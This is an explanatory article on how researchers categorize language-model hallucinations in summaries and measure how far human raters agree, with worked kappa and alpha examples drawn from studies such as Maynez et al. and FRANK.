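# Hallucination categories and how far human raters agree on them

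## What does a rater label, and how is agreement measured?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Language models summarize articles, answer questions and hold conversations, and some of what they write is fluent but wrong. For example, a summary may name a city that the article never mentions, or a chat assistant may cite a court case that never took place. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, though they define the word in several ways. Since about 2020, they have sorted the errors into categories, first for automatic summaries and later for chat assistants' answers.

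Before anyone can claim that one model hallucinates more than another, or that a program detects hallucinations well, human raters (called "annotators" in many papers) have to read the output and decide which parts are errors. If two raters read the same sentence under the same instructions and choose different labels, the number of hallucinations in a dataset depends partly on who labeled it. Agreement measures quantify that dependence.

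### From a model's output to a label

A rater labels a model's output, such as a five-sentence summary of a news article, and usually also receives the source, the text that the model worked from. With the source, the rater can judge faithfulness, which is whether the source supports the output, regardless of whether the output is true. A rater without a source has to judge factuality, which is whether the output is true, from memory or by looking things up. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Comparison with the source was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and for 11 the surveyors could not work out what the raters had checked against.

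Written guidelines define each label and explain how to handle awkward cases. Suppose the article says a company cut hundreds of jobs and the summary says 600. Without a rule about added detail, one rater will accept the sentence and another will flag it. In the survey, 46 evaluations included guidelines, but only six gave examples.

The task also needs a unit of annotation, the piece of text that gets one label. It may be a word, a span (a stretch of words that the rater marks), a single claim, a sentence or a whole answer. If a ten-sentence answer contains one invented date, its hallucination rate is 10% when raters label sentences and 100% when they label whole answers. The unit also affects how much the rater has to decide. A rater who marks spans must choose where each one starts and stops, whereas the ends of a sentence are already fixed. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder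 Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) note that people who divide a text into segments tend to agree on the bulk of each segment but differ over its exact boundaries.

Several raters then label the same units. In the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, they were most often students or crowd workers, followed closely by experts. The most common task, in 28 of the 64 evaluations, was to pick a category, such as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". In others, the raters gave a score on a scale or marked spans. Raters have to work alone, because if they discuss a case before recording a label, their agreement can't show whether a fresh group would reach the same result. Artstein and Poesio cite the advice of Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, who recommends using at least three raters, choosing them by stated criteria, fixing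 the instructions in advance and letting nobody confer.

Finally, researchers choose a rule for merging the raters' labels into one. The simplest is a majority vote. Another is adjudication, where the raters label independently and then discuss their disagreements, or a further rater settles them. Some teams use statistical software instead. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, collected four labels per sentence from crowd workers and merged them with MACE, which estimates how trustworthy each rater is and weights the labels accordingly.

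### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. Suppose raters A and B each label 100 sentences as "faithful" or "hallucinated". Both say "faithful" on 45 and "hallucinated" on another 45. They disagree on the remaining ten, with each rater saying "hallucinated" on five. Raw agreement is 90%.

Some of that agreement would have come about anyway. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing a coin would match on half the sentences, and with three equally likely labels they would match on a third, so raw agreement favours schemes with few categories. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, removes the expected share:

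κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Chance agreement is the share of items to which A gave a label multiplied by the share to which B gave it, summed over all labels. In the example, both raters used each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

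Cohen's κ is for two raters. For larger groups, most authors use Fleiss's κ, introduced in 1971 in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*. Every item must have the same number of ratings, but they need not come from the same people. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averaged over all items. If two of three raters label a sentence "faithful" and the third does not, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the sentence scores one third. Fleiss's κ estimates chance agreement from the label shares of all raters pooled together, whereas Cohen's κ uses each rater's shares separately. Artstein and Poesio show that this usually makes little difference. In their table of 100 items with 70% raw agreement, separate shares give 0.348 and pooled shares give 0.341.

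With more than two raters, "agreement" is ambiguous. Suppose three raters are unanimous on 80 of 100 sentences and split two to one on the other 20. Complete agreement is 80%, but pairwise agreement is about 87%, because one of the three pairs of raters agrees on each split sentence. If 80% of all the labels were "faithful", chance agreement is 0.68 and Fleiss's κ, which corrects pairwise agreement for chance, is 0.58.

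Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's α accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). An item with only one rating is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. α can also count some disagreements more than others, which is useful when the categories have an order. Rawte and colleagues, for instance, graded hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming, and a disagreement between "mild" and "alarming" is worse than one between neighbouring grades. The weighting affects the result. In Krippendorff's example of four raters and 12 items, with seven ratings missing, α is 0.743 when every disagreement counts the same, 0.815 when the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as numbers at equal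 distances. An α for a graded scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the weighting.

Agreement on spans needs a different measure. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the common practice of treating one rater's spans as correct and scoring the other's against them with F1, which is twice the number of matching spans divided by the sum of the two raters' span counts. If A marks ten spans, B marks eight and six match exactly, F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. Under exact matching, "in March 2019" and "March 2019" do not match. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so an F1 of 0.67 is not equivalent to a κ of 0.67.

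### When hallucinations are rare

In the example above, half the sentences contained a hallucination. In many datasets far fewer do, and κ depends strongly on prevalence, the share of items that carry a given label. In the table, the ten disagreements stay the same and only the mix of labels on the other 90 sentences changes.

| | Balanced | Hallucinations rare | No shared hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
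| Both say "faithful" | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both say "hallucinated" | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A says "hallucinated" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "hallucinated" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, each rater says "faithful" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The raters' actual agreement is 0.90, which is 0.08 above chance out of a possible 0.18, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Statisticians often call this combination of high agreement and low κ a paradox. Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified, because two people who wrote "faithful" on almost everything without reading would also agree most of the time. They show that when one label is rare, κ is close to the fraction of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. Here A flagged ten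 sentences and B flagged five of the same ones, so the fraction is 0.5, close to the κ of 0.44.

So κ does track agreement on the label that hallucination researchers care about most, but a lower κ does not necessarily mean worse raters. Two raters who each catch 90% of hallucinations, correctly pass 90% of faithful sentences, and make their mistakes independently will agree on 82% of sentences, regardless of how many are hallucinated. Their κ, however, is 0.64 if half the sentences are hallucinated, 0.39 if one in ten is, and 0.25 if one in twenty is. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots κ against prevalence for raters of this kind and finds that the effect becomes evident when the more common label reaches a prevalence of about 60%. κ values for an error-prone older model and a better one are therefore not directly comparable, even if the same people labelled both models' outputs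 under the same guidelines.

Some statisticians prefer Kilem Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found it much steadier than κ when one label dominates. But this steadiness can hide disagreement about hallucinations. AC1 is 0.88 for the middle column of the table and 0.89 for the last one, where the raters did not agree on a single hallucination. It is safer to report several measures together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of how consistently language models label the safety of other models' answers, reports raw agreement with κ and α for this reason. Reporting the four counts is better still, because readers can compute any of these measures from them.

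Rare labels also make κ imprecise. The value of 0.44 depends on the 15 sentences that at least one rater flagged, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.73. For the balanced set the interval is about 0.68 to 0.92.

### Reading a published figure

Many papers describe κ values in words, usually with the labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for discussing how two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". A κ below zero is "poor". Above zero, agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" beyond that. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* also gives a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman, who kept the cut-offs but called the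 band from zero to 0.20 "poor" and the top two bands "good" and "very good".

These bands are conventions with no theoretical basis for the cut-offs. Content analysts use a stricter rule, which computational linguists adopted from them. Under this rule, values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubted that one threshold could suit every purpose. The bands are also not adjusted for prevalence, so the first two columns of the worked example count as "substantial" and "moderate" although the raters disagreed equally often.

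High agreement shows that labels are reproducible, but raters can share a bias and all be wrong. For example, if a guideline told raters to flag every number missing from the source, they would agree closely, but they would also wrongly flag a summary that correctly turned "six of the twelve" into "50%". Low agreement does not prove that the raters were careless, because, as James points out, it may reflect real ambiguity in the text.

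To test correctness, researchers often compare raters' labels with an expert's. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls agreement between raters reliability and agreement with a gold standard validity. The two can differ widely, particularly when the raters' labels are combined by majority vote. If three raters each match the expert on 80% of sentences, with independent errors and an even mix of labels, any two of them agree on 68% of sentences, a κ of 0.36. Their majority vote matches the expert on about 90%, a κ of 0.79. Voting usually helps less than this because real raters tend to make mistakes on the same hard sentences. Even so, a paper that reports only the majority vote's agreement with the expert has not shown that one rater could replace another.

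A single κ over several categories can also hide which distinctions raters disagree on. Suppose two raters sort 100 sentences into "faithful", "contradicts the source" and "adds something to the source". They agree on which 70 are faithful. Of the other 30, both call eight contradictions and both call another eight additions. On the remaining 14, one rater chooses contradiction and the other addition, with each rater choosing contradiction seven times. Overall κ is 0.70, which is "substantial" in the Landis and Koch bands. The raters agree completely on which sentences are faithful, but their agreement on the type of error is little better than chance, with a κ of 0.07 among the 30 flagged sentences.

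Merging categories can raise the figure for the same reason. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a doctor and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 people on a four-step scale, with a κ of 0.13. Combining the two lowest steps raised κ to 0.19, and also combining the two highest raised it to 0.31, although the original ratings stayed the same. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* therefore advises computing κ for each category separately. Artstein and Poesio ask authors to publish the full table of raters' choices.

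Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 evaluations, of which 27 reported no agreement measure, 20 reported high agreement and only two reported low agreement. They suspect that some teams that found poor agreement did not report it. If so, the published values make hallucination labels look more reproducible than they are.

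## What do "intrinsic", "extrinsic", "faithful" and "factual" mean?

An agreement figure for "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations means little unless the reader knows which definitions the raters used. Researchers use each word in at least two senses, sometimes while citing the same paper, and use "factual" for two different criteria.

### The original definitions

The two categories developed in research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by computer systems. They define a hallucination as a span of the summary that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article don't count.

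They then sorted hallucinations by where the content came from. In an intrinsic hallucination, the system takes material from the article and combines it into something the article does not support. In an extrinsic hallucination, it adds information that a reader could not infer from the article. Their main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article also mentions the mayor at the time, Boris Johnson, and Goldsmith's likely rival, Sadiq Khan.

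One system called Goldsmith a "Former London mayoral candidate" and another called Khan a "Former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed both errors as intrinsic because the systems used terms and concepts from the article to build descriptions that the article doesn't confirm. A third system wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name doesn't appear in the article. The year of the election, "2016", is also extrinsic, and both a system and the BBC journalist added it.

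The year was correct. Maynez and colleagues therefore treated truth separately and called true content that is missing from the article a factual hallucination. A factual hallucination can be extrinsic, like "2016", or intrinsic. To illustrate the intrinsic kind, they imagined an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who knows the facts might write "President Obama".

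They also argued that true additions can be acceptable in a summary, because people who summarize a text use their own words and draw on what they already know. A lively sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. They acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. A ban on additions would rule out most of the journalists' own summaries. Raters found extrinsic hallucinations in 73.1% of them, largely because the BBC "summary" is the article's opening sentence and often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The argument applies to few of the systems' hallucinations, since even for the best system over 90% were erroneous.

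### How the line moved

Many later papers take their definitions from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which covers summarization, dialogue, translation and several other tasks. In the survey, an intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

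Ji and colleagues presented these definitions as following three earlier papers, but only *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) has the contradiction wording. It was published about ten months before Ji and colleagues' larger survey. Maynez and colleagues do not require a contradiction, and neither does *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), a study of dialogue systems that draw on a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. In that study, an intrinsic hallucination gives people or things from the graph a relationship they do not have. Huang and colleagues in turn credited Maynez and colleagues, and neither survey pointed out that the meaning had changed.

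The narrower definition changes how some phrases are labelled. The article about Goldsmith leaves open whether he had stood for mayor before, so it neither supports nor contradicts "Former London mayoral candidate", and the phrase changes from intrinsic to extrinsic. "Nigel" was originally extrinsic because the name isn't in the article, but it becomes intrinsic because it contradicts the first name the article gives, Zac.

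The survey's example has the same problem. Ji and colleagues illustrate intrinsic hallucination with a summary that gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, when the source gives 2019. Since 2021 does not appear in the source, a rater trained on the original definitions could reasonably choose "extrinsic". The two versions of the definitions lead to the same label only when a system contradicts the source using the source's own material, or adds new material on a point the source leaves open, as with "2016".

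The example from Huang and colleagues fits both senses. Their source reports an earthquake north of the city of Lucca, and a summary places it in "central Italy". They count "central" as a contradiction of "north". The source also mentions an older earthquake in central Abruzzo, so a rater could equally say that the system mixed up two events. It is debatable whether the summary contradicts the source at all, because Lucca is in Tuscany, which official Italian statistics place in central Italy.

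The narrower definitions are easier to apply because a rater can decide whether the source supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither by comparing two texts. Programs for textual entailment, which test whether one text follows from another, already sort pairs of texts into these three groups, and Huang and colleagues borrowed the word "neutral" from them for extrinsic errors. Under the original definitions, a rater has to judge how a hallucination arose. Maynez and colleagues wanted to connect each category to a cause: a system that represents the document poorly will tend to produce intrinsic hallucinations, and one that largely ignores it will tend to produce extrinsic ones. But a rater sees only the finished sentence and has to guess the cause from whether the words occur in the source.

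Both senses remained in use. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) defines intrinsic errors as misinterpretations of the article, and reports them in 22.0% of summaries and extrinsic errors in 58.8%. These shares could change considerably if raters applied the narrower wording to the same summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) also keeps the older sense. More recent work tends to follow the survey. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats the narrower pair as the foundational one, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits Ji's group with the distinction. Research on chat assistants has since given "extrinsic" another meaning, based on the model's training data.

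### Two questions and six cells

Raters can avoid much of the confusion by answering two questions separately. The first, for faithfulness, is whether the source supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the point. The second, for factuality, is whether the statement is true. Together, the answers give six possible combinations.

A short text from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) can illustrate all six. The text says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after "the initial outbreak in 2014". It says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and then complete successful trials. It also says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready "this year", although trials have started. The text is wrong about the initial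 outbreak, since the first known outbreaks were in 1976 and the large West African epidemic was in 2014.

| Relation to the source | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. | The initial Ebola outbreak was in 2014. |
| Contradicted | The first known Ebola outbreaks were in 1976. | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Not mentioned | China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | The first Ebola vaccine is a pill. |

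If a source is entirely correct, every claim it supports is true and every claim it contradicts is false. A claim can therefore be "supported but false" or "contradicted but true" only when the source is wrong. In both cases, a rater checking faithfulness and a rater checking factuality will give opposite verdicts, even if neither makes a mistake.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give an example of a true answer that contradicts its source. The source has the wrong founding year for Google, 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. They class the answer as an intrinsic hallucination. They also argue that it exposes a flaw in the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, which they say counts every true output as faithful. But under the definitions from Maynez's and Ji's groups, an answer can be both true and unfaithful, as the Google answer is.

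Rating instructions may still rule out this combination in practice. When Maynez and colleagues asked raters whether summaries with hallucinations were true, they gave them the article and allowed them to search Wikipedia and Google. But the raters had to label a summary "not factual" if it contradicted the article. A summary that correctly fixed an error in the article would therefore have counted as false, and the study's published rates of factual hallucination exclude such cases.

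Maynez and colleagues count everything in the lower two rows of the grid as hallucination, including true statements. Under the narrower definitions, "intrinsic" is the "contradicted" row and "extrinsic" is the "not mentioned" row. The original "intrinsic" has no row of its own because it depends on where the system found its material, which neither of the grid's questions covers.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to keep the criteria apart. In one example, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a general question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify the reference for truth, how much of it the model can see, and which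 source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and only false claims are hallucinations.

Hallucinations are the "false" column of the grid if the reference is the real world, and the "contradicted" row if it is the source. With the source as the reference, the sentence about China becomes "unknown" unless the designers also declare the source complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their own summarization example. The choice of reference matters a lot for summaries, because most of the hallucinations that Maynez's raters found were extrinsic.

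"Factual" also has more than one meaning. Maynez and colleagues use it to mean true in the world. Ji and colleagues adopted this usage but noted that other authors measure factual correctness against the source. Pagnoni and colleagues, for example, treat the article as the "world", so they count a summary as factual if the article supports it. By this standard, the sentence that dates the initial Ebola outbreak to 2014 is factual.

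### Finer schemes

Pagnoni and colleagues divided errors into seven types to learn what kinds of mistake different systems make. These types form the basis of FRANK, their dataset for testing programs that detect errors in summaries. Their examples use the Ebola text.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or the relationship it expresses | The FDA "rejected" the Ebola vaccine |
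| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the "COVID-19 vaccine" in 2019 |
| Circumstance | A detail such as time or place | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in "2014" |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
| Discourse link | The order or logical connection of statements | Trials come first and sequencing afterwards |
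| Out of article | Information that is absent from the source | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
| Grammatical | Grammar so poor that the meaning is lost | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Raters first decided whether each sentence was factual and then chose one or more error types for those that were not. They labelled 2,250 summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one error in 43% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and in 92% of the summaries of BBC articles. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in the BBC summaries. Only about 1% of errors fitted none of the seven types.

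Most of these types describe which part of a statement is wrong, while the rows of the grid describe how the whole statement relates to the source. For example, a wrong year is a circumstance error whether the system took it from another sentence in the source or made it up. Coreference and grammatical errors may not fit the grid, because a rater who cannot tell what a statement means cannot compare it with the source.

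Pagnoni and colleagues equate their out-of-article error with what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucination. The two categories clearly match for the example of China's vaccine trials, but less clearly for "Former London mayoral candidate". A rater could call the latter an entity error, because the system gave Goldsmith an unsupported attribute, or an out-of-article error, because nobody can deduce the attribute from the article. Anyone converting labels from one scheme to the other would therefore have to reread at least some of the sentences.

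The seven types don't distinguish true additions from false ones. The scheme counts China's trials as an error, although a Chinese company had begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine in March 2020. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) made truth the main distinction. They labelled the entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, in 800 computer-written summaries of BBC articles. An entity was "non-hallucinated" if the source entailed it. If not, it was a "factual hallucination" or a "non-factual hallucination", depending on what the raters found online. In one summary, the system expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name weren't in the article, but both were correct and helpful to a reader.

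Of 2,838 entities, 441 were factual hallucinations and 421 were non-factual ones, so about half of the added entities were true. Another 55 were intrinsic in the original sense, such as a number that the source gives for a different event. Cao and colleagues left these out of their experiments. Maynez's group had found that over 90% of hallucinations were erroneous, but the two results are not directly comparable because Cao's group studied a newer system and judged one entity at a time. Maynez's raters judged each summary as a whole, so a correct "2016" counted as part of a false summary if the same sentence also misnamed the candidate.

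Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, went further and removed confirmed additions from the error categories. Raters marked spans in 600 summaries as intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors or "world knowledge", meaning content that is missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. One system's summary of an article about a football match included the phrase "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", in which "Manchester City" was an extrinsic error and "Wayne" was world knowledge. The system had assigned a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne" but only 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City". Cao and Wang found that this pattern held more generally, which gave them a technical reason to separate world knowledge from extrinsic errors.

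As a result, "extrinsic" covers less in Cao and Wang's data than in Maynez's. Under the original definitions, "Wayne" would be an extrinsic hallucination. Cao and Wang report extrinsic errors in 58.7% of the BBC summaries from one system and 44.0% from another, and they compare their results favourably with the error rates of the older systems in Maynez's study. At least part of any difference arises because Cao and Wang don't count true additions as extrinsic errors.

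The schemes classify the sentence about China differently. Maynez's and Ji's groups would both call it an extrinsic hallucination, and Maynez's would add that it is factual. In FRANK it is an out-of-article error. Cao, Dong and Cheung would label its added entity a factual hallucination. Cao and Wang would call it world knowledge and not count it as an error if Wikipedia confirmed it.

### What the definitions leave out

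The computational linguist Kees van Deemter criticized such definitions in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). Van Deemter examined how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data, such as a table of weather readings, into prose. He argued that researchers are still unclear about important aspects of evaluation. He proposed a logic-based synthesis of the existing classifications, but added that it would not remove the limitations of all current thinking about hallucination.

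The grid partly addresses the complaint about clarity. Ji and colleagues define hallucination in general as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which combines two different faults and does not mention truth. Raters who use the grid have to state both how they think a statement relates to the source and whether they believe it, so a reader can tell which of the two they disagree about.

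The grid can identify hallucinations, where part of the output does not follow from the source, but not omissions, where part of the source does not follow from the output. A one-line summary of the Ebola text might state that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year and leave out that trials have started. The source supports the statement, so the summary has no fault under the grid, although it gives the reader a gloomier picture than the source does. To rate omissions, raters would also need a rule about which ones matter, since every summary leaves something out.

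The grid also assumes that a statement has one definite meaning. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives examples of statements that do not. Readers disagreed about whether a sentence about a basketball team's "frontcourt" was an error, because some took the word to mean three players and others two. Whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close" also depends on the reader. Another basketball report gave one player's points for the Grizzlies and then, in the next sentence, the points of Isaiah Thomas, who had scored them for the opposing team. The sentence about Thomas is supported and true if raters judge only its literal content, but contradicted and false if they also count what most readers would infer, that he played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call it a hallucination, because it leads readers to believe something untrue. The grid allows either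 verdict and has no rule for choosing between them.

The boundary between "supported" and "not mentioned" depends on how much inference the guidelines allow. If an article describes Obama's work in the White House, a rater who may use general knowledge will mark "President Obama" as supported, but one who may use only the article's wording will not. Maynez and colleagues did not count as hallucination anything a reader can infer from the document, which leaves each rater to decide how far inference may go.

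Raters also cannot always judge whether a statement is true or false, because they may find no evidence that settles it. Cao and colleagues labelled an entity non-factual if a search neither proved nor disproved it, and Cao and Wang counted unverifiable additions as extrinsic errors, whereas Liu and colleagues keep "unknown" as a separate value. A grid for practical rating would need a third column for these cases, because otherwise some true statements that raters could not confirm will be labelled "false".

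Finally, the six cells don't distinguish errors by importance. Reiter compares two false statements in a summary of a medical consultation. A false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. Both errors belong in the same column. A system with more errors in total may still be safer if fewer of them are serious.

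## How well did raters agree on these categories for summaries?

Agreement among raters of automatic summaries has ranged from a κ of about 0.1 to above 0.9. Raters usually agreed more on whether a passage contained an error than on the type of error, though few studies measured agreement on type separately.

### Faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic

Maynez and colleagues tested their own definitions on 500 BBC articles. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four by computer systems and one by a BBC journalist. The researchers trained their raters, who were all fluent in English, in two pilot studies on other articles. Three raters then compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked every unsupported span and labeled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers instructed them not to let the quality of the summary influence them.

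Agreement was calculated word by word, with each word labelled faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Fleiss's κ ranged from 0.67 to 0.73 across summaries by the four systems and the journalists, which is "substantial" in the Landis and Koch bands. Each κ covers all three labels, so it does not show how well raters agreed on intrinsic versus extrinsic. Some of the disagreement may also be about where spans began or ended, which could affect many words because the average span was six to eight words long.

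Raters may have found it harder to agree on intrinsic hallucinations than on extrinsic ones, judging by the published counts. In the four systems' 2,000 summaries, the average rater marked about 750 intrinsic spans and 2,020 extrinsic spans. All three raters labeled the same word intrinsic in about 370 summaries and the same word extrinsic in about 1,335. The number of summaries with unanimous agreement was therefore about half the average rater's span count for intrinsic hallucinations and two thirds for extrinsic ones. This comparison is crude because one summary can contain several spans and because raters are less likely to be unanimous about a rare label.

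*SummaC* (2021), which introduces a benchmark for programs that detect inconsistent summaries, re-analyses the released labels and gives a Fleiss's κ of 0.80 for this dataset. The benchmark merges intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one "inconsistent" label and applies it to whole summaries. If the 0.80 refers to these merged labels, some of the original disagreement was about the type of hallucination or exactly which words to mark. Neither *SummaC* nor *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, which also lists 0.80, gives a κ for intrinsic versus extrinsic alone, but someone could calculate one from the words that all three raters marked as unsupported.

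Raters agreed more on whether summaries were true. Three raters, who could search the web, judged each of 1,869 system summaries with hallucinations, and κ was 0.88 for one system and 0.91 for the other three. The table's caption describes all its κ values as word-level, although the raters judged truth once per summary. Maynez and colleagues do not explain the calculation, but they may have copied each verdict to every word of the summary, which would give longer summaries more weight.

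Raters also agree more easily on whether a whole summary is false, because two raters can call it false for different reasons. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* notes that older systems often made obvious errors that recent ones do not. The values around 0.9 may therefore not hold for newer systems.

Disagreement also affected the study's error rates. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three raters had marked the same word, which happened in about 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries. They sent 1,869 on to the truth task, apparently every summary in which at least one rater had marked something. If so, about 340 summaries had words marked by one or two raters but no word marked by all three, and the published rates count these as faithful.

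### Whether a sentence is wrong, and in what way

Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement on the error type separately. For their FRANK dataset, three crowd workers labelled each of 4,942 summary sentences. The workers had completed a tutorial and scored above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept checking them with artificial errors during the task.

Raters judged whether each sentence was factual, meaning supported by the article, with a κ of 0.58. On average, 91% of raters agreed with the majority. This percentage overstates agreement because at least two of three raters must agree when there are only two labels, which makes 67% the minimum. A 91% average means that all three raters agreed on about 73% of sentences, and pairs of raters agreed on about 82% on average.

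Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement on error type using only the sentences that all three workers had called non-factual. With eight categories (the seven error types and "other"), κ was 0.39. They describe this as moderate, but it is "fair" in the Landis and Koch bands. Agreement on correct sentences cannot inflate this value, so it measures agreement on types more directly than Maynez's does. It may still overstate agreement, because it leaves out sentences where the workers disagreed about whether there was an error.

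FRANK's highest agreement figure, a κ of 0.86, compares the majority vote of three workers with one expert's labels on 201 items. It therefore does not measure how often two individual workers agree. Pagnoni and colleagues write that the items came from 20 summaries, but 20 articles would fit the count of 201 better, since the summaries had between one and three sentences on average.

Pagnoni and colleagues compare the 0.86 with results from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke and colleagues, 2019). Two members of Falke's laboratory labelled 140 sentences from 50 summaries and merged their labels into a gold standard. Falke and colleagues then collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and used MACE to merge the labels from groups of different sizes. Pagnoni and colleagues put the agreement between three workers and the gold standard at κ = 0.65. It levelled off at 0.74 with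 nine workers. Falke and colleagues do not report how often the two laboratory members agreed, so it is unclear how much higher the crowd could have scored.

Pagnoni and colleagues credit their interface and procedure for the improvement, but the prevalence of errors could explain part of it. Suppose merged crowd labels match the expert on 94% of the sentences with errors and 94% of those without. κ is then 0.86 if 30% of sentences contain errors, but 0.73 if only 10% do. FRANK's agreement figures imply that workers called about 31% of sentences non-factual. Falke and colleagues write that most of the sentences in their task were correct. In a larger sample, they found errors in only 8% to 26% of summaries, depending on the system, and those summaries averaged almost three sentences.

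### Similar labels, different units

Two studies from 2021 used nearly the same four labels on summaries of BBC articles and got very different results. Cao and Wang hired two fluent English speakers with extensive experience in labelling summary errors, who had to find and mark the spans themselves. Their agreement (κ) was 0.35 on summaries of BBC articles and 0.45 on those of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The raters discussed their disagreements after every 50 samples, which should have made their later labels more alike.

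In the study by Cao and colleagues, two of the authors and three graduate students labelled entities such as names and dates. κ was 0.81 on 800 entities, and on average 93.1% of raters agreed with the majority.

"World knowledge" in the first study closely matches "factual hallucination" in the second, and "extrinsic error" matches "non-factual hallucination". The other two labels in each study were for intrinsic errors and correct content. Both studies also used summaries by the same model, BART, so the number of categories and the type of text cannot explain much of the gap between 0.35 and 0.81. The unit being labelled is a more likely explanation. Cao and colleagues extracted the entities in advance, so their raters did not have to find the errors or decide where each began and ended. A name or date is also easier to look up than a description of an event. But the raters differed too,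 because two of them had helped to design the study.

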